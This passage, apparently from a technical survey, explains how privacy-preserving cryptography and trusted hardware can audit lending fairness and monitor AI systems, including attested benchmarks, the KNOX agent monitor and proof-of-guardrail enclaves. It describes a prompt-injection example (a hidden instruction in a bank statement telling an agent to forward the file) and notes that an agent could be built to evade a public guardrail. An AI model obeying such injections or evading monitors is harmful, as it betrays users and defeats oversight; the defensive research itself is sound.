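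Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying every key, so a real key consists of hundreds or thousands of secret numbers. Without the noise, an attacker with enough ciphertexts of known values could still find these numbers by solving simultaneous equations. The noise makes each equation slightly wrong, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such a system. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors.

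Adding two ciphertexts adds the values inside. If (236, 748) is a second encryption of 1, with a noise of −4, its sum with the first is (649, 742) on the clock, which decrypts to 199 and rounds to 2. The noises also add, and once their total passes 50 in either direction, the rounding gives the wrong digit.

Multiplication uses up this margin much faster. Suppose two ciphertexts each contain a 3 with a noise of 4, so both would decrypt to 304 before rounding. Their product is 92,416, and dividing by 100 to restore the scale gives 924, which is a 9 with a noise of 24. Adding them would give a noise of only 8. The noise grows because each value multiplies the other's noise, and over a chain of multiplications this growth is exponential. Real schemes add more noise, because the server multiplies the masked numbers and then has to bring the result back to its original form.

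If the number of multiplications is known in advance, the modulus can be made large enough to leave room for the noise. Otherwise the server needs bootstrapping. The key holder gives it an encrypted copy of the secret key, which it uses to run the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext without seeing the value. The rounding step removes the old noise and produces a new ciphertext of the same value with a fixed, small amount of noise. The server must do this before the noise passes the limit, because after that the rounding gives the wrong value and bootstrapping cannot correct it.

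### Which scheme suits which metric

The main schemes differ in what they encrypt and in which operations are fast.

| Scheme | Encrypted values | Fast operations | Suitable metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV and BGV | Whole numbers, exactly | Sums and products | Counts, gaps in approval rates |
| CKKS | Real numbers, approximately | Sums and products | Average scores, error rates, statistics on drift |
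| TFHE | Single bits | Comparisons, logic, bootstrapping | Thresholds, rules about sequences of events |

BFV keeps the value in the upper digits and the noise in the lower ones, as in the toy example, while BGV does the reverse. CKKS treats the noise as one more rounding error and never removes it from the value. All three can pack thousands of numbers into the slots of one ciphertext and process them together. TFHE handles bits well but is slow at arithmetic. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers can take several seconds.

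Some fairness metrics can be computed without any of these schemes. LinkedIn's system uses Paillier encryption, an older method that can only add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. The team whose product is under test already holds the scores, so it compares them with thresholds before encryption. This saves a great deal of computation, but the tester has to trust the product team to do the comparisons correctly. Tests of statistical significance normally require squaring values, which Paillier encryption cannot do, so Osoba and colleagues instead draw 1,000 random resamples of the encrypted table and see how much the group averages vary.

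### The weekly check on encrypted labels

The weekly check suits BFV or BGV, because it counts people:

1. The agency creates the keys and packs its 1,000 group labels into a ciphertext with 1,024 slots, leaving zeros in the last 24. It sends the ciphertext to the lender.
2. The lender multiplies each slot by its own decision for that applicant. The slots now contain 1 for each approved member of group A and 0 for everyone else.
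3. The lender makes a copy with the slots rotated by 512 places and adds it to the original. It repeats this with rotations of 256, 128 and so on down to 1. After ten steps, every slot contains the total.
4. The agency decrypts the result and reads 300.

With four slots, for example, rotating (1, 0, 1, 1) by two places gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and adding the two gives (2, 1, 2, 1). Rotating that by one place and adding again gives (3, 3, 3, 3). Real ciphertexts often have more than 1,024 slots, and the extra slots would then hold partial sums. The lender has to blank out these slots, or the agency could subtract one partial sum from the next and recover individual decisions.

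Each party sends one ciphertext, and the lender never has to multiply two encrypted values. But the agency learns that the lender approved 300 people in group A, and it needs the total of 460 approvals to finish the check. In the multiparty version, both totals stayed secret.

The lender can hide the counts by multiplying each applicant's label by 1,000*d* − 460, which is 540 for an approval and −460 for a rejection, and adding up the results. Group A has 300 of each, so the sum is 162,000 − 138,000 = 24,000, which is the left side of the original test. The agency compares this with 12,000, which it can calculate from its own list, but it still learns the size of the gap. To reveal only the verdict, the lender can add a random number to the encrypted sum before returning it. The agency then holds the masked sum and the lender holds the random number. These are secret shares of the true sum,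 so the two can use multiparty computation to compare it with 12,000.

### Rules about sequences of readings

A specification may also depend on the order of events. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka et al., 2022) presents a protocol for a patient whose glucose sensor sends encrypted readings to a server. The protocol must hide the readings from the server and the server's specification from the patient.

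Each rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until". One rule requires low glucose to recover within 25 minutes. Software turns each rule into an automaton, a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. If the input each minute is either "low" or "not low", this rule needs 27 states: one for normal readings, 25 to count low readings in a row, and one for a violation.

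The server cannot follow the automaton in the usual way, because it cannot read the input that determines the next state. TFHE offers a way round this with a multiplexer, an operation that uses an encrypted bit to select one of two ciphertexts without revealing which. Banno and colleagues start from an earlier algorithm that works backwards:

1. The server gives each state a value, 1 if it is a violation and 0 if not.
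2. It takes the last encrypted bit. From any state, the automaton would move to one state on a 1 and to another on a 0, so the server uses the bit to select between the values of those two states. It does this for every state.
3. It repeats this with each earlier bit. When it reaches the first one, the value of the starting state is the encrypted verdict.

The server calculates the outcome for every possible state, so it does not need the true one. But it cannot begin until the last reading has arrived, which makes this method useless for continuous monitoring.

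Banno and colleagues offer two solutions. The first, Reverse, builds an automaton that gives the same verdicts as the original when it reads the input backwards. The server works backwards through this automaton, which lets it process the readings in their normal order and return a verdict after each one. However, the reversed automaton can be exponentially larger than the original.

The second, Block, cuts the stream into short blocks and works backwards through each to build an encrypted table of the state the automaton would reach from each possible starting state. The server then uses the encrypted current state to select the right row. The automaton stays at its original size, but the selection needs a form of bootstrapping about ten times slower than the ordinary kind.

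They tested both on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, taking one reading a minute and encoding it in nine bits. The times are averages per reading on a 32-core workstation, and the glucose levels are in mg/dL.

| Rule | States | States when reversed | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22.2 s | 0.184 s |
| Always between about 70 and 180 | 21 | 20 | 0.002 s | 0.173 s |
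| Readings below 64 recover within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 0.004 s | 0.206 s |

For another rule, with 7,026 states, the reversed automaton did not fit into memory, while Block took 0.049 seconds per reading. The server knows the rule in advance, so it can choose the better algorithm for it. This way, all six rules in the test took less than 0.2 seconds per reading, which leaves plenty of time before the next one. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took about 1.5 seconds to encrypt a reading, which is also fast enough.

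When the patient decrypts the result, they can also examine its noise, which could reveal something about the server's operations and therefore about its rule. To prevent this, the server randomises the ciphertext before returning it. In the weekly check, the lender needs to do the same to protect its decisions.

### Rules with arithmetic, and newer work

TFHE is so slow at arithmetic that Banno and colleagues' protocol is impractical for a rule such as "keep a safe distance", where the distance depends on the speeds of two cars. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) handles such rules by combining TFHE with a second scheme, CKKS. The client encrypts its measurements with CKKS, and the server calculates how far each quantity is above or below its limit, converts the sign of the result to a TFHE bit, and feeds the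 bit to the automaton. A lending rule about a gap above five points in three weeks out of eight also requires arithmetic, then a comparison, then a memory of earlier weeks.

Converting between schemes takes most of the time. Waga and colleagues cut the total time by about 30% by scaling the values to use the full available range, which let them convert only the top 24 of 64 bits. On a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, checking the glucose rules took 0.25 to 0.52 seconds per reading with the better algorithm. The older TFHE-only tool was faster wherever both worked, but it ran out of memory on two rules. The new method keeps the automaton smaller by feeding it one bit per comparison instead of nine per reading.

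Checking the driving rule took at best 0.51 seconds per reading. Waga and colleagues consider this likely to be fast enough for a driver alert, because it is close to human reaction time. But their test data contained a reading every 0.5 seconds, so the server would fall further behind with each one and be more than a minute late after an hour. The published speed is therefore slightly too slow for continuous use, though a somewhat faster machine would solve this.

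An auditor may also want to know when a metric changed. Suppose the approval gap over six weeks is 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 and 10 points, an average of 7. A standard method compares the running total with what it would have been at a steady 7 points a week. The shortfall is 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 points. It peaks in week three, which shows that the change came after that week. *Secure Change-Point Detection for Time Series under Homomorphic Encryption* (Mazzone, Micali and Pronesti, 2026) carries out this kind of analysis entirely in CKKS.

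Finding the peak requires comparisons, which CKKS can only approximate with sums and products. One of the polynomials the method uses is (35*x* − 35*x*³ + 21*x*⁵ − 5*x*⁷)/16. Applying it once turns 0.5 into 0.86, and applying it again gives 0.999. Repeated applications move positive numbers towards 1 and negative numbers towards −1, so applying the polynomial to the difference between two numbers shows which is larger. Each application takes at least three multiplications in a row, and numbers close to zero need more applications. Even so, the method processed a million points in under three minutes. Adding random noise to the data before sending it, instead of encrypting it, put the change point more than 30% off in a series of 10,000 points.

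Other recent work on private monitoring uses multiparty computation. *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll and Hang, 2025) uses garbled circuits. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) handles rules in which readings can arrive at any moment. No finite automaton can represent such rules, so Banno and colleagues' approach does not apply. The protocol works only on finished recordings and gives both parties the margin by which the system passed. That margin can reveal a lot about the readings. For example, if glucose must stay at or above 70 and the result is +3, the tester knows that the lowest reading was 73.

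### Who holds the key

In Banno and colleagues' protocol, the patient holds the key and is the only one who learns the verdict. This suits someone who outsources a health check, but it would be useless to a regulator monitoring a lender. If only the lender held the key, it could decrypt a fail and report a pass. A lender that sees the verdicts could also work out a secret threshold by repeatedly submitting invented data.

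Giving the monitor the key instead would let it decrypt the inputs as well as the verdict. But if both parties follow the protocol, the monitor can learn the verdict without holding the key or seeing the data. In one option of the LinkedIn system, the tester masks the encrypted result with random numbers, the key holder decrypts it and returns the masked values, and the tester removes the mask. Henzinger and colleagues, whose garbled-circuit protocol tells the monitor the verdict, argue that the HE protocol cannot be changed to do this without also showing the monitor the data. That claim is too strong under the assumption they make for their own protocol, that both parties follow it.

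The masking does not protect against parties that cheat. A lender that holds the key could subtract 12,000 from the masked number before returning it, and the auditor would see a gap of exactly five points. The auditor could guard against this by asking for a second masked number that contains the result multiplied by a secret factor, since a lender that altered the first number would not know how to alter the second to match. A dishonest auditor could also send a masked loan record instead of the masked result, and the lender could not tell.

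A third party can hold the key instead. In one of Waga and colleagues' examples, cars encrypt their positions and speeds with a public key, a server monitors the encrypted data, and a digital road sign holds the private key and displays the warning. The server sends the sign only the encrypted result. This protects the drivers as long as the server does not also pass their ciphertexts to whoever runs the sign.

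Several parties can also share the key, so that decryption needs all of them or an agreed number. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a multiparty form of CKKS to train a model across several data holders. For a regulator, splitting the key between the auditor and the agency is probably the best option, because either can refuse to decrypt anything other than the agreed result. But this brings back the collusion risk of secret sharing.

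### Checking that the server did the right calculation

In the weekly check, the agency holds the key and learns the result, so the lender cannot misreport the verdict. But the lender does the calculation, and plain HE gives the agency no evidence that the lender did the right one. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, so the lender could ignore its real decisions and return an encryption of 276. With 460 approvals in total, that implies 276 approvals out of 600 in group A and 184 out of 400 in group B, an approval rate of 46% in both.

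A wrong calculation can also expose the agency's data. Suppose the lender takes one applicant's encrypted label, multiplies it by 100, adds 276 and returns the result. The agency decrypts 276 and announces a pass if the applicant belongs to group B, or decrypts 376 and announces a fail if the applicant belongs to group A. The lender learns one person's group from each verdict without breaking the encryption. Security proofs for plain HE usually assume a semi-honest server, which would not attempt this attack. Banno and colleagues make the same assumption and leave dishonest servers to future work.

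Verifiable HE adds evidence that the server applied the agreed function. The most general method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. The lender would prove that the returned ciphertext was computed from the agency's ciphertext and a fixed list of decisions, without revealing the decisions. This would prevent both frauds, but the proof has to cover every operation on very large ciphertexts, including any bootstrapping, so it can take much more computation than the calculation itself. The weekly check is among the easier cases because it has only one multiplication and ten rotations.

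Some tasks allow checks that take less computation. A data owner who outsources the same calculation for many records can mix in test records with known answers, and the server cannot tell which records are tests because everything is encrypted. The owner can also have two servers do the same work and compare their answers, as long as the servers don't coordinate. Neither check helps much in the weekly example, because only the lender knows its decisions.

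Proofs could also replace HE altogether. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes an audit in which a provider uses a random sample with equal numbers from two groups to prove that the gap between them is within a limit, without revealing any individual's group to the auditor. But the provider has to know each individual's group, and in the lending example it must not know this. None of these methods shows that the list of decisions is genuine.

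### When a decrypted result exposes the key

Publishing a decrypted CKKS result can reveal the secret key, a weakness that exact schemes largely avoid. In the toy example, the agency decrypted (413, 994) to 103 and rounded to 1. CKKS skips the rounding because it treats the extra 3 as a small error in the answer. If the agency publishes 103, anyone who has the ciphertext can subtract 103 from 994 and learn that the key multiplied by 413 gives 891 on the clock. The only solution is 7, the secret key. If the agency had published 1 instead, the noise would have remained unknown.

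Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio demonstrated this attack on real CKKS software in 2021. Recovering a real key requires thousands of equations, but one packed ciphertext can supply them all if the key holder shares the full decrypted list. A cloud server that stores the ciphertexts and later receives the decrypted results can carry out the attack without deviating from any protocol.

The usual remedy is for the key holder to add fresh random noise to a decrypted result before sharing it. For a strong guarantee, this noise must be far larger than the noise already there, often by a factor of a million or more, so the calculation has to run at higher precision to keep the published figure accurate. Rounding the published gap to 10.0 points also helps, but a value close to a rounding boundary can still reveal something about the noise. Exact schemes also need settings that make wrong decryptions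 extremely rare, because a wrong decryption shows that the noise passed the limit.

Several of the monitoring designs avoid the attack because they do not share decrypted CKKS results. Waga and colleagues use CKKS only for intermediate steps, and their final result is a single TFHE bit. In Mazzone and colleagues' design, the data owner keeps the decrypted result, and they state that their security model does not cover passing it on. A regulator that publishes CKKS results every week is more exposed, because each result can give an attacker more equations about the same key. The added noise must be large enough to protect all the results the regulator will publish before it changes the key.

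## Monitoring inside attested hardware: trusted execution environments

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead decrypts the data and runs an ordinary program on it, inside an area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The program runs at close to normal speed and can be as complicated as the auditor likes. But the parties have to trust the hardware maker, and they need to know which program will receive their data before they send any.

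### How a TEE protects data and identifies code

The processor isolates the protected memory by blocking every outside attempt to read or change it, even by the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that a cloud company uses to divide one machine among many customers). The processor also encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips with a key that never leaves the processor, so an employee who copies the contents of the chips gets only ciphertext.

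The agency in the lending example also needs to know, from a distance, which program is running. Remote attestation provides this as a signed statement from the hardware:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. The program generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
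3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the program's public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number stops anyone from presenting an old statement as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature using certificates from the hardware's maker. It then compares the measurement with the expected value, which it can calculate by building the program from published source code.
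5. If both are right, the verifier encrypts its data with the program's public key and sends it. Only the attested program can decrypt it.

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code does what it should. If a program prints the agency's whole list, the hardware will measure and sign it like any other program. Somebody has to read the source code, and the parties have to agree on the measurement of the version that was read.

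The measurement covers what the hardware loads at the start, not the data that arrive later. To link a result to its inputs, the program hashes the inputs and the result, and the hardware signs those hashes together with the measurement.

### The weekly check in a TEE

In the lender's case, the auditor could write a short program that reads a list of decisions, a list of groups and a limit, and outputs pass or fail. The lender and the agency read the source code, build the program and note its measurement. Each week the cloud company starts the program, and all three parties check the attestation before sending their encrypted inputs. The program matches the two lists, finds that 24,000 exceeds 12,000, and outputs fail. The hardware signs the verdict and the hashes of the inputs.

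Those hashes should include a secret random number. Otherwise, someone who already knew 999 of the agency's labels could hash both possible lists and see which one matched.

The TEE acts much like the honest third party in the standard security definition. None of the parties sees another's input, and the auditor can keep the limit secret by sending it encrypted. If a cloud employee changes the program so that it always reports a pass, its measurement also changes, and the parties notice. Unlike with MPC, the parties don't need to exchange messages during the calculation. The auditor can also add a significance test or a SHAP explanation without designing a new protocol.

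Like that third party, the TEE neither ensures that inputs are authentic nor limits what outputs reveal. If the lender invents 20 approvals in group B, the hardware signs a passing result based on the false data.

A rule about three bad weeks in eight is harder, because the program has to keep earlier results after it shuts down. It can encrypt its record with a key that the hardware gives only to a program with the same measurement, and store the ciphertext on the cloud company's disk. The company cannot read or alter the record, but it can return an old copy from before the last bad week (a rollback). The auditor can prevent this by keeping a hash of the latest record and sending it with the next week's limit, so the program can reject an older copy.

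### From small enclaves to whole machines and GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect an enclave, which is part of a single program. Early versions had little protected memory, and developers usually had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts. Flores's complaint that TEEs restrict programming languages, software dependencies and storage fits this generation best.

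AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine with its own operating system, and ordinary Linux software can run in it with few changes. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer similar protection. A verifier monitoring a model on such a GPU needs evidence about both the GPU and the main processor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs the machine-learning library PyTorch on an H100. Intel software attests the main processor, and a separate NVIDIA service attests the GPU.

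Confidential virtual machines largely remove the restrictions on languages and dependencies. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial in which researchers could import any Python package. But every package becomes part of the code the parties must trust, and updating one changes the measurement. For the weekly check, a small enclave with a few hundred lines of code is easier to inspect than a virtual machine with a complete copy of Linux.

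*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon enclaves, which have no permanent storage. The model therefore had to be copied in for each session, which took up to two minutes. The lack of storage is an advantage for a single audit, because nothing carries over to the next session, but a monitor that needs records from earlier sessions has to keep them outside the enclave.

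### An early fairness audit in enclaves

*Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2022) presents a system built with SGX that is close to the weekly check. One enclave runs the company's model, another collects test data from its owners, and a third, which belongs to the regulator, calculates the fairness metrics. The company's enclave and the regulator's enclave check each other's attestations. The regulator receives the model's predictions but never the model. If the model passes, the regulator's enclave issues a certificate that customers can verify.

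SGX added little time. On Adult, a standard dataset about income, comparing the rates of favourable predictions took 108 milliseconds without SGX and 119 with it. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the time rose 26%, from 2.45 to 3.09 milliseconds, because the fixed overhead of using an enclave is a larger share of a short calculation. Predictions slowed down more, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 depending on the type of model.

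Park and colleagues compare these times with the 802 and 250 milliseconds that Kilbertus and colleagues needed for the same two datasets with MPC. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different machines and the SGX times don't include computing the model's predictions. The enclave can also inspect the test data before using it, for example to check whether one group is badly under-represented, which would take extra work in MPC.

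Park and colleagues also calculate how much data a regulator needs if some group labels are false. Suppose that the regulator wants to be 95% sure that the true gap between two groups is below ε. Let *G* be the gap in the test data, α the largest chance that a label is wrong, and β the size of the smaller group divided by that of the larger. The smaller group then needs at least

2 / (ε − *G* − 2γ)² × ln 80

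people, where γ = 2α / (β(1 − α) + α), and *G* must be smaller than ε − 2γ.

For the lender, ε is 0.05 and β is 400/600. Even if all labels are correct and the measured gap is zero, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,500 people, which is nearly nine weeks of applications from group B. If one label in 200 may be false, it gives about 21,700, or more than a year's applications. The formula is conservative, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

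### Attested benchmarks for language models

Schnabl and colleagues apply the same idea to language model benchmarks. The model's provider does not want to hand over the model, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions to a provider who could train on them. Both encrypt their material for an enclave, which runs the auditor's code on the model and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs this result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

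The provider never sees the auditor's code, so it has to rely on the enclave to release only the result. A dishonest auditor could still hide a little information about the model in the digits of a score, though rounding the score would limit how much.

The prototype used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU and had limited memory, so the prototype stored each parameter in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. The tests compared the enclave with ordinary machines and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

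| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It cost more than twice as much as the ordinary four-core machine because it required renting a machine twice as large. Most of the difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from running a language model without a GPU.

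By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the prototype cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as GPU inference. The figure they state, 21.7 times, compares the GPU with the ordinary four-core machine. They expect a GPU with its own protection to reduce the ratio to about five. Even the prototype could be good enough for a weekly test, since generating 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80.

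Compression also weakens the audit. In this design, an enclave compresses the model and proves that the small version came from the large one. A provider can then audit the small version and deploy the large one. But the proof does not show that the two behave alike, and the difference in their general knowledge scores suggests that they may not.

In this prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and rents it out. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that a user can rely on whichever attestation they prefer. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it weakens confidentiality, because one broken TEE is enough to leak the model and the questions.

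### KNOX: checking an agent's actions

A benchmark measures a model's answers, but an AI agent also takes actions, some of which, such as sending an email, cannot be undone when a problem appears in a weekly report. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) present a monitor that runs inside a TEE and checks each action before the agent carries it out. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies test AI systems before release. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one.

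KNOX divides an agent into a planner, which reads only the user's request, and an executor, which carries out the plan. Suppose the lender's agent must read a loan application and email the decision to the applicant. An attacker could hide an instruction in an attached bank statement, telling the agent to forward the file to another address. This prompt injection can affect the executor but not the planner, which never reads the statement.

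From the request, the planner produces an attested policy manifest. This lists the expected tool calls in order and sets four kinds of check, called guards:

- The trajectory guard allows a tool call only if its hash equals that of the next expected call. A different tool, recipient or order gives a mismatch.
- The system call guard limits what the tools may ask of the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network.
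- The stop guard ends the run when it reaches a time limit or another stop condition.
- The regulation guard asks a separate language model, the judge, whether sharing a piece of data is legal under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA). The judge considers who sends what to whom, about whom and for what purpose. A hospital may send lab results to an insurer for payment, for example, but sending them to a marketing company is a different matter.

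A program called the attested reference monitor applies the guards to every tool call and blocks any call that fails. It cannot detect the system calls a tool makes while running, so KNOX uses Linux filters to block system calls that the manifest does not allow.

### One attestation for the whole run

KNOX records each call, check and result in an attested execution graph. Every record *i* has a measurement *mᵢ*, which is a hash of its contents, and KNOX links the records in a chain:

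*cᵢ* = H(*cᵢ*₋₁, *i*, *mᵢ*)

H is the hash function. Deleting, altering or reordering a record changes the chain's final value. A separate hash covers the shape of the graph, which branches when the planner divides the work among sub-agents.

The hashes alone don't prove that the records are genuine, because anyone could invent records and calculate a matching chain. The hardware therefore signs the final value and the hash of the graph's shape at the end of the run. This single attestation takes about four milliseconds and covers the entire graph, however long it is. A regulator can recalculate the hashes offline, compare them with the signed values, and confirm that every permitted call matches the manifest. Several regulators can do this without trusting one another.

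The graph contains the actual tool calls but not the model's parameters. In the lender's case, these calls would include applicants' email addresses and perhaps their finances. KNOX therefore protects the company's model from the regulator, but the applicants' data would need further protection.

### How well KNOX detected violations

Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. They took 40 simulated services, such as Gmail and Amazon, from a public benchmark for prompt injection and wrote functions that returned placeholder responses. The planner and the judge were separate copies of Qwen3.5-9B, and three other models served in turn as the executor. The runs had up to six tasks and six sub-agents. The test set had 75 lawful and 75 unlawful disclosures, plus 400 cases for the other guards, 200 of them violations.

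The trajectory, system call and stop guards made no errors, which is largely to be expected because they compare each action with an exact list or limit. The result for system calls depends on the Linux filters. In a separate set of 100 cases, the reference monitor alone prevented 74% of violations. It stopped all those visible to it but only 48% of those that happened inside a tool. The monitor and filters together stopped all violations.

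Exact matching also blocks harmless changes of plan. The planner has to specify the details of each call in advance, which is difficult if an email must quote a document that the agent has not yet read. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness because a regulator mainly wants to know how often an agent departs from its plan. The test used placeholder responses, so it provides little evidence of how many legitimate tasks would fail.

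The regulation guard did make mistakes, and the results varied with the executor:

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, almost one unlawful disclosure in five got through. Duddu and colleagues concede that they can measure the judge's accuracy but not prove it. A regulator can use the attestation to confirm which judge model ran and can test that model separately, but a correctly signed decision may still be wrong.

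### What the overhead below 1% includes

Duddu and colleagues report that KNOX adds less than 1% to the running time of models already running inside the TEE. This overhead includes the time to build the graph, make the simple comparisons, hash the records, obtain the hardware attestation and sign the records.

| Guard | Added time | Model running time | Highest overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30–53 ms | 29–231 s | 0.125% |
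| Trajectory | 19–41 ms | 5.9–117 s | 0.384% |
| System call | 19–32 ms | 4.5–79 s | 0.521% |
| Stop | 18–27 ms | 2.8–77 s | 0.699% |

The added time does not include running the judge. Duddu and colleagues do not report the judge's running time separately, but the model running time is much longer for the regulation guard than for the others. This suggests that they counted the judge's time as model running time, which makes the overhead look smaller. An operator without KNOX would not run a judge, so its running time is part of the monitoring overhead.

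The figure also excludes a one-off hash of each model's parameters and the slowdown from the TEE, which Duddu and colleagues put at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks. The result is good evidence that keeping a signed record of an agent's actions takes little extra time, but it does not measure the full overhead compared with an unprotected, unmonitored agent.

The attestation also does not directly show that KNOX installed the right Linux filters, because KNOX creates new filters for each request and the hardware measures the operating system only at launch. A regulator can see from the signed manifest which system calls KNOX should have allowed. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the filters to the hardware's measurements in future work. Elsewhere they write that a regulator can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy, which is a stronger claim than the current attestation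 supports.

The design also assumes that the attacker controls only outside material such as web pages, and that the planner and executor are standard public models. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. A company trying to deceive a regulator might use attacks outside these limits.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks unsafe ones. A user of an online agent normally can't tell whether the developer has switched its guardrail on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a public program in a TEE contains the guardrail and loads the developer's private agent. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through this program. For each reply, the hardware signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and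 the reply.

They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's enclaves. Verification failed, as it should, in all 210 trials in which they altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply. Running the agent and guardrail in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than running them outside. Creating an attestation took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent as a small server, but still only $0.19 an hour.

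Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The guardrail's code must be public so that users can check its measurement, but this also lets a dishonest developer study the code and design an agent that evades the guardrail. The agent might also exploit a bug in the surrounding program, particularly if it can run commands inside the enclave.

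In the experiments, the agent's language model and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers, which the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore shows that the enclave sent its requests to the right services, but not which models those services ran. A lender that used a commercial model this way would have the same problem.

### Outside evaluators using enclaves

AI laboratories have begun to let outside evaluators test models in enclaves. A 2024 trial by Trask and colleagues involved the non-profit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. It used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret material. The enclave was a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud service.

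The researcher wrote the test using invented data in the same format as the real data. The enclave received the model and the questions only after staff at both organisations had reviewed and approved the code. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The reviewers could see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide in a real evaluation.

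In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. They used unpublished prompts, some from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

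This is much stronger evidence than the earlier trial, because both sides had real secrets. But the accounts come from the participants, and Google supplied both the model and the cloud service. An evaluator who worries about the cloud company has to rely on the attestation and the chip makers. The test happened only once, so it gives no evidence about repeated monitoring of a deployed model.

Reviewing code is harder when the code is secret. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which uses OpenMined's PySyft software, lets each party redact parts of its code before the other approves it. This protects trade secrets, but the other party then approves code it cannot fully check. If a monitor runs weekly, the parties can reuse their approval until someone changes the program, so they don't have to repeat the review before every run.

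## Whether hardware can be trusted against the party that owns it

When outside evaluators tested Gemini in Google's cloud, they relied on TEEs to hide their prompts from Google, which owned the machines. A TEE keeps out the owner's software, but the owner can still open the case and tamper with the hardware. If the lender runs the weekly check on its own server, the party with the most reason to cheat has physical access to that server.

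The objection to using TEEs in such cases has three premises:

1. The operator often has physical access to the machine that runs the monitor.
2. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on current server TEEs.
3. Anyone with a stolen attestation key can vouch for a computation that never took place.

If all three are true, attestation alone cannot stop a hostile operator from cheating.

### Who can reach the machine

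In the lending example, the monitor runs on a cloud company's machine, which the lender cannot touch. But as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud*, an attestation report certifies which code is running on a genuine chip, not where the chip is. A lender that has promised to use a reputable cloud company could run the same program on a server in its own basement, and the report would pass the usual checks.

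People other than the owner can also get physical access to the hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a data centre to let them in. The paper's own attack requires one brief visit, after which the attacker can do the rest through software.

The first premise therefore holds for any company that runs the monitor on its own servers. If a company claims to use someone else's servers, the auditor needs evidence beyond the attestation.

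### The published physical attacks

Researchers have published at least four physical attacks on server TEEs since the autumn of 2025. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Two of them, TEE.fail and DDRop, also require control of the machine's software, which the owner already has.

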